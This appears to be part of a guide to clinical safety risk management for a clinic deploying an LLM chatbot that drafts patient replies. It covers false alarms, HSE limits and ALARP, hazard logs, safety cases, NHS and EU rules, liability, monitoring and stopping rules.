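False alarms can make a control less effective. Suppose the dose and allergy check wrongly holds 5% of drafts. It would then raise 50 false alarms and 1.5 real ones a week, so each of the five doctors would see ten false alarms a week and a real one about every three weeks. Liu and Gao note that false alarms are a main reason software developers avoid programs that analyse code. A doctor who can override the hold will be tempted to do so without reading it. If the doctors dismissed half of the real alarms along with the false ones, the check would catch a quarter of serious errors instead of half.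 Even if the doctors' own catches remained independent, 3 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1.5 errors a week would reach patients instead of one.

Asking doctors to take every alarm seriously is an administrative control, with the usual weaknesses. Making the alarms fewer and easier to judge is better. A doctor can resolve an alarm that shows "record: 0.5 mg; draft: 5 mg" in seconds, but has to search the letter to resolve one that says "possible medication issue". The clinic should also record what triggers each false alarm. If 40 of the 50 come from brand names that the software doesn't recognise, adding those names to its drug list would leave about seven false alarms for each real one instead of 33.

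## Deciding whether to deploy, and keeping the decision up to date

With software checking doses and allergies and a doctor reading every draft, the clinic would still send patients about one serious error a week. Someone has to decide whether this residual risk is acceptable. They can compare it with a fixed limit, ask whether the clinic could reasonably reduce it further, or compare it with the risk of the present way of working, but these methods don't always give the same answer.

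### Fixed limits

HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* sorts risks into three regions. An unacceptable risk normally rules out an activity whatever its benefits, and a broadly acceptable one is so small that regulators seldom ask for further reductions. People put up with the tolerable risks in between for the benefits, provided that the risks are properly assessed, kept as low as reasonably practicable and reviewed. For members of the public, HSE puts the upper boundary at a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year and the lower one at 1 in a million.

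To use these limits, the clinic has to turn errors into deaths. Suppose it has 10,000 patients, and one in 100 of the serious errors that reach a patient is fatal. The average patient's yearly risk is then

52 × 1/100 ÷ 10,000 = 0.000052, or about 1 in 19,000,

which is tolerable. If the doctors' review were the only control, 104 errors would get through and the risk would be 1 in 9,600, just inside the unacceptable region.

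Nobody has measured the "one in 100", and if it were one in ten, both arrangements would exceed the limit. The average also hides differences in risk between patients. If two thirds of the errors concern 1,000 patients on high-risk drugs, those patients' risk is about 1 in 2,900 even with both controls. HSE describes its limits as guidelines and says that they rarely decide a case, partly because most industries do much better. Exceeding the limit is a good reason for the clinic to stop and think, but staying under it is only weak evidence that the risk is acceptable.

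### As low as reasonably practicable

HSE requires risks to be reduced to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means an employer may leave out a control only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives the extreme examples of spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees, which is grossly disproportionate, and spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people, which is not. The greater the risk, the more the cost must exceed the benefit before an employer can leave out the control. For a new technology with no established good practice, HSE expects people to weigh the remaining controls from first principles.

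Suppose the clinic is considering having a second doctor review the 100 weekly drafts about medication. At two minutes a draft and £100 an hour, this would cost about £17,000 a year. If two thirds of the serious errors are in those drafts, the second doctor might stop six of the 52, given how often two doctors miss the same errors. The cost would be about £3,000 per error stopped, or £300,000 per death prevented. Few people would call this grossly disproportionate, so the clinic should add the second doctor even though it already meets the fixed limit.

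Having a third doctor read the same material would cost as much as the second and stop fewer errors. Safehand's *ALARP in digital health* (2018) describes these diminishing returns and adds that reducing one risk further may be impossible without creating another. That would happen at the clinic if all this reading left doctors too little time to see patients. Safehand also warns against deciding too soon that a risk can't reasonably be reduced further just because a change is awkward or the supplier hasn't planned it.

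### Comparison with the present way of working

By the earlier estimate, doctors writing every reply themselves would make two serious errors a week, or 104 a year. Using the chatbot with both controls would halve that number. On this test, the clinic should deploy the chatbot, and each year of delay would lead to 52 avoidable serious errors.

The comparison is unfair to the doctors, though, because the same software could check their letters. If it caught half of their serious errors too, only 52 a year would get through, even without a chatbot. The whole gain in safety would then come from the software check.

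The chatbot might still prevent harm by saving time. We estimated earlier that it would save 11 hours a week, enough to write 165 replies. Suppose that without the chatbot those replies would go out a day late, and that one delay in 500 would keep a patient from urgent care. About 17 patients a year would then face serious harm because the clinic had not deployed the chatbot. The clinic should look for such cases in its own records, since this number is easy to exaggerate or ignore.

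Few studies so far have counted both benefits and harms. *From model failure to system harm* describes a study in 16 Kenyan primary care clinics, where reviewers found actively harmful recommendations from a language model in 115 of 1,469 consultations. Only 67 of these recommendations appeared in the final notes. In 118 consultations, an existing risk was fully mitigated. Counting only the harmful output would have made the tool look much worse than it was. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in how often treatment had failed after 14 days. This measures patient outcomes directly, but it could easily miss a rare fatal error.

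*Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* compared physicians' hospital records for poisoned patients with records by ChatGPT and DeepSeek. Reviewers judged 2 of 256 records by physicians to be potentially very harmful, compared with 5 of 256 by ChatGPT and 8 of 256 by DeepSeek. The study reports a significant difference, but a standard chi-squared test that treats the records as independent gives a p-value of about 0.16, so chance could explain the difference. Physicians also wrote such records, so a clinic that demanded none from a chatbot would be holding it to a standard that its own staff don't meet.

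### Where the tests disagree

| Arrangement | Serious errors reaching patients each year | Under the limit of 1 in 10,000? | As low as reasonably practicable? | Compared with doctors writing unaided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors write every reply | 104 | No | No, if the software check is affordable | – |
| Chatbot drafts, doctors review | 104 | No | No, for the same reason | The same |
| Chatbot drafts, doctors review, software checks | 52 | Yes | Not until a second doctor reads the medication drafts | Half as many |
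| Doctors write every reply, software checks | 52 | Yes | Depends on what a second reader would cost and catch | Half as many |

If a manager applied the fixed limit only to new tools, they would reject the second arrangement and keep the first, even though the two are equally dangerous. Relying on the comparison instead would lead them to approve the third and never pay for the second doctor.

The clinic should first compare the chatbot with the best version of the present service it could run, rather than the one it has now. This step comes first because it doesn't depend on the guess about deaths, as long as the two kinds of error are equally deadly. The clinic can then use the ALARP test to choose further controls, and treat the fixed limit as an alarm.

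### One entry in the hazard log

The log needs a rating for each hazard as well as a decision about the whole service. Suppose the clinic rates likelihood by how often it expects the harm to occur, in bands that differ by a factor of ten. "Medium" means once every one to ten years, "low" means once every ten to 100 years, and "very low" means less often than that. Its entry for wrong doses might look like this.

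| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | A reply about to go to a patient gives a dose ten times too high |
| Cause | The chatbot repeats the patient's typing error or generates a plausible number |
| Harm | Overdose, possibly fatal |
| Initial rating | Major severity, medium likelihood: 3. Labellers found 5 such errors in 1,000 medication drafts, which means about 26 a year (range 8 to 61). The clinic assumes that one in 100 would be fatal |
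| Control: software holds any draft whose dose differs from the record | It held 45 of 60 planted wrong doses in October 2026 |
| Control: the doctor compares the dose with the live record | Doctors caught 5 of the 15 that the software missed |
| Control: the reply asks the patient to phone if the label differs | No evidence, so no credit |
| Residual rating | Major severity, low likelihood: 3. Ten of the 60 planted errors passed both controls, so about 4 a year would reach patients |
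| Further action | A second doctor reads medication drafts from January 2027 |
| Owner | The senior partner, who can switch the chatbot off |
| Review date | 1 March 2027, or at once after any trigger in the monitoring plan |

An out-of-date drug list, which would defeat the software check, needs its own entry.

The rating stays at 3 although the controls stop five sixths of the wrong doses. According to *Safety Risk Matrices*, from Britain's Ministry of Defence, the risk within one cell can vary by a factor of 100 when neighbouring bands differ by a factor of ten. The clinic should therefore write the estimated number beside every rating, as in this entry.

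An organisation can also set a fixed limit for these scores. If the clinic accepted only residual scores of 2 or less, this entry would fail. The clinic could lower the score by barring the chatbot from messages about doses. If the sorting software still let a tenth of them through to the chatbot, its wrong doses would reach patients less than once every two years, and the score would fall to 2. But doctors would then have to answer the rest of those messages. If they made two thirds as many dose errors as the chatbot and the software stopped three quarters of these, about 4 wrong doses a year would still reach patients. The score would improve only because the log doesn't cover the doctors' own replies.

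### Controls with no evidence

Many logs would describe the doctor's review only as "user will check", without supporting evidence. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* reports that health professionals considered an AI scribe safe as long as someone examined each note before submitting it. The evidence came from the same professionals, who audited a random selection of their own notes and reported the results. A doctor who misses an omission while signing a note will probably miss it again in the audit.

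RDaSH requires its staff to record evidence in the hazard log that each control is in place. This helps, but a screenshot of the "approve" button would meet the requirement. The clinic therefore also needs to measure what share of errors doctors catch, using planted errors or labelled drafts that doctors have already reviewed.

A related mistake is to lower the residual rating without measuring the control's effect. Suppose a manager enters "doctor reviews every draft" and lowers the likelihood rating for wrong doses from medium to very low. For the new rating to be correct, expected deaths must fall from 0.26 a year to less than 0.01, so the doctors would have to catch more than 96% of the wrong doses. If they catch a third, expected deaths fall to 0.17 a year and the likelihood is still medium. Calculating the catch rate that a lower rating requires takes a minute and is enough to find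 most of these mistakes.

Changes to the log can create the same false impression later. Safehand points out that, under the NHS guidance, a new control seems to count as "existing" once it is in place, which would lower the initial rating instead of the residual one. The clinic should change the initial rating only if the chatbot or the task changes, so that people can still see how much depends on the controls.

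### What a safety case adds

A hazard log deals with hazards one at a time, while a safety case is an argument from the evidence that the whole system is safe enough for a particular use, place and time. MOD's *SMP11. Hazard Log* notes that the log also makes safety decisions traceable. The safety case has to justify those decisions to someone who might disagree.

The clinic's main claim could be that patients will receive fewer serious errors than if doctors wrote the replies with the same software check. Its present figures don't support this, since both arrangements let through 52 serious errors a year. The clinic would have to justify the chatbot by its faster replies, or show that the second doctor reduces serious errors. It could miss this problem even with fifty well-kept log entries, because no single entry compares the two services.

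*Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025) proposes using documents about the model, such as descriptions of its design and training data, as early evidence in the log and the safety case. These documents can help the clinic find hazards, but they can't show whether its doctors notice a missing warning. The safety case should also list the assumptions that would invalidate it if false, starting with the one in 100 deaths.

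### What the NHS standard requires

The standard for organisations that deploy health software, DCB0160, dates from 2018, and NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018) lists it as still active. It requires the clinic to nominate a clinical safety officer, keep a hazard log and produce a safety case. The officer must be a senior clinician with current professional registration and suitable training. NHS England advises practices without such a person to ask their commissioning organisation or primary care network for help, but the practice remains responsible for using the software safely. At RDaSH, the chief executive or the director of health informatics accepts the residual risk when authorising deployment, so the person who compiled the log doesn't make the decision.

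According to NHS England's 2026 review, organisations must currently "have regard to" the standards, which is a weaker duty than the mandatory compliance described in older NHS guidance. Parliament has since strengthened the underlying law to a duty to comply, and extended it to suppliers in February 2026. Future versions of the standards will probably use these powers.

A consultation on revising both standards ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026. NHS England has promised a report on the responses but appears not to have published one by early December, so the 2018 requirements still apply. The focus groups before the consultation all identified AI governance as a gap and also wanted stronger monitoring after deployment. A clinic that waits for the new version will meanwhile have no NHS rule for measuring a doctor's review.

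In *My submission to the national review of clinical risk management standards*, Flashman (2026) defends the standards but complains that organisations have reduced them to paperwork for procurement. Flashman, chief digital officer of the charity Patient Safety Learning, wants to involve patients, feed digital incidents into national learning, and give safety officers time, authority and protection. The last of these matters most for the clinic, because a safety officer who can't delay a launch can do little except record its risks.

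### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act wouldn't normally cover an English clinic, but it would cover one in Ireland if the chatbot counted as high-risk. Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. The article also names automation bias as something they should remain aware of.

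Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to follow the supplier's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and monitor the system in use. If the organisation has reason to think that the system presents a serious risk, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the authorities.

The EU postponed these duties in an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says the duties will now begin on 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. The later date would probably apply to a chatbot that regulators treat as a medical device. Danish Standards says the delay should mean that companies have the technical standards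 and guidelines they need before the duties begin.

Neither article sets a minimum catch rate. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard, because Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions can't prevent it. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) studied systems that screen job applicants using another company's model. They found that the supplier may not get the technical details it needs from the model's developer, and that employers may then struggle to maintain meaningful oversight. The clinic can partly make up for missing technical details by testing its own drafts and reviewers, which it can do without knowing how the model works.

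### Who answers for an error

Professionals generally answer for what they sign, whoever or whatever drafted it. Courts have punished lawyers who filed invented citations, and a doctor who approves a dangerous letter may have to explain it to a professional regulator. The clinic may also be liable, and may try to recover money from the supplier if the contract allows. How liability is divided among them is unsettled. *Beyond human ears*, on AI scribes, lists unclear responsibility for errors as a legal risk. *Regulation of AI in healthcare*, a call for evidence by the MHRA, the British medicines and devices regulator, asked how the parties who deploy AI medical devices should divide liability.

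In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that people who supervise automated systems can be blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. She compared the nearest human operator to a car's crumple zone, except that the operator protects the technology and the organisation behind it instead of the driver. At the clinic, the doctor who had 45 seconds for a draft and approved a wrong dose could take the blame. The supplier could point to its instruction that a doctor must check everything, and the manager could point out that the doctor had approved the draft.

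Ben Green (2022) criticized regulation on similar grounds in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people are largely unable to do the oversight these policies expect. Requiring it can make things worse, because it gives governments a reason to adopt faulty algorithms and lets them shift responsibility to front-line staff.

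A weak check can still be worth having. If the clinic's doctors catch one serious error in three, removing their review would raise the number reaching patients from two a week to three. Doctors may also know things about a patient that aren't in the record, and a named doctor gives the patient someone to question. Responsibility may even help the doctor, by giving them a strong reason to refuse to review 40 drafts in half an hour.

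Both sides can be right, because one defends the review itself and the other criticises what people claim for it. Green wants organisations to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show with evidence that the proposed oversight works before they rely on it. He doesn't propose simply removing people. The clinic can meet these requirements in its safety case by stating the measured miss rate and the minimum time for each draft. The partner who accepts those figures should sign the decision. If a doctor then misses an error within the expected rate, the clinic will have a record that it knew such errors would occur and chose to go ahead.

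### What to monitor

The decision to deploy applies only to the chatbot, task and workload that the clinic tested. RDaSH reviews each risk at least once a year, but a provider can change a model at any time, so the clinic also needs triggers for an earlier review.

| What to record | What triggers a new analysis |
|---|---|
| The version of the model, the prompt and the leaflets behind each draft | Any change, or a sudden shift in the drafts that suggests one |
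| The kinds of message the chatbot answers | A new task, or a new group of patients |
| Drafts per doctor and time spent on each | Less time per draft than when the clinic measured the miss rate |
| The share of drafts that doctors edit or reject | A marked fall |
| Planted errors caught and missed | More misses than expected |
| Complaints, pharmacists' queries and errors found in labelled samples | Any serious harm, or a near miss that the log doesn't explain |

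*Conversational Large Language Models for Vestibular Diagnosis in Outpatient Clinics*, a study of chatbots that assess dizziness, also recommends documenting the model and prompt versions. Without that record, the clinic couldn't tell which patients had received advice from a faulty version.

A rise in volume can weaken the review without anyone intending it. If the number of drafts grew from 1,000 to 1,500 a week and the doctors still had 33 hours to review them, the time for each draft would fall from two minutes to 80 seconds.

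The edit rate is harder to interpret. Suppose doctors changed a third of the drafts in January and only 15% in June. The drafts may have improved, or the doctors may have stopped reading them closely. The clinic can check the first possibility with a sample of labelled drafts, and the second by planting errors and seeing whether the doctors catch them. It shouldn't report the lower edit rate as a success until it has checked.

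A low number of complaints does not prove that the chatbot is safe either. If patients or pharmacists reported one in ten of the 52 serious errors a year, the clinic would hear of about five a year, and of none in about 65% of months. NHS England advises practices that learn of an incident to tell the supplier and the commissioner and to use the national reporting service, since other clinics may have the same fault.

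### When to stop

The clinic should write its stopping rules before launch, when nobody depends on the chatbot yet. For example, if the dose check is off, the chatbot drafts nothing about medication. If the model changes without notice, the clinic pauses the riskier topics until staff have compared new drafts with old ones. If a patient comes to serious harm because of a reply, all drafting stops until the clinic understands the cause.

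The clinic needs a numerical rule to detect a gradual decline. Suppose it plants 20 errors a month, in the same mix as the real ones, and the software and doctors together normally miss a third of them. The clinic could stop using the chatbot if they miss 12 or more. If the controls were working as usual, this would happen by chance in about 1.3% of months, or about once in six years. If the share missed doubled to two thirds, two serious errors a week would reach patients, as many as when doctors write unaided, and the clinic would lose the benefit that justified deployment. It would have about an 81% chance of detecting that change in the first month.

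The clinic also needs a practical way to stop using the chatbot. By the earlier estimate, the doctors would need 11 more hours a week to write every reply themselves, so the clinic should decide in advance where those hours will come from. Otherwise, stopping would leave a queue of unanswered patients, and the senior partner would be strongly tempted to put it off for another month. Before restarting the chatbot, the clinic should correct the cause of the problem, repeat the planted-error test and have the partner sign a new decision.
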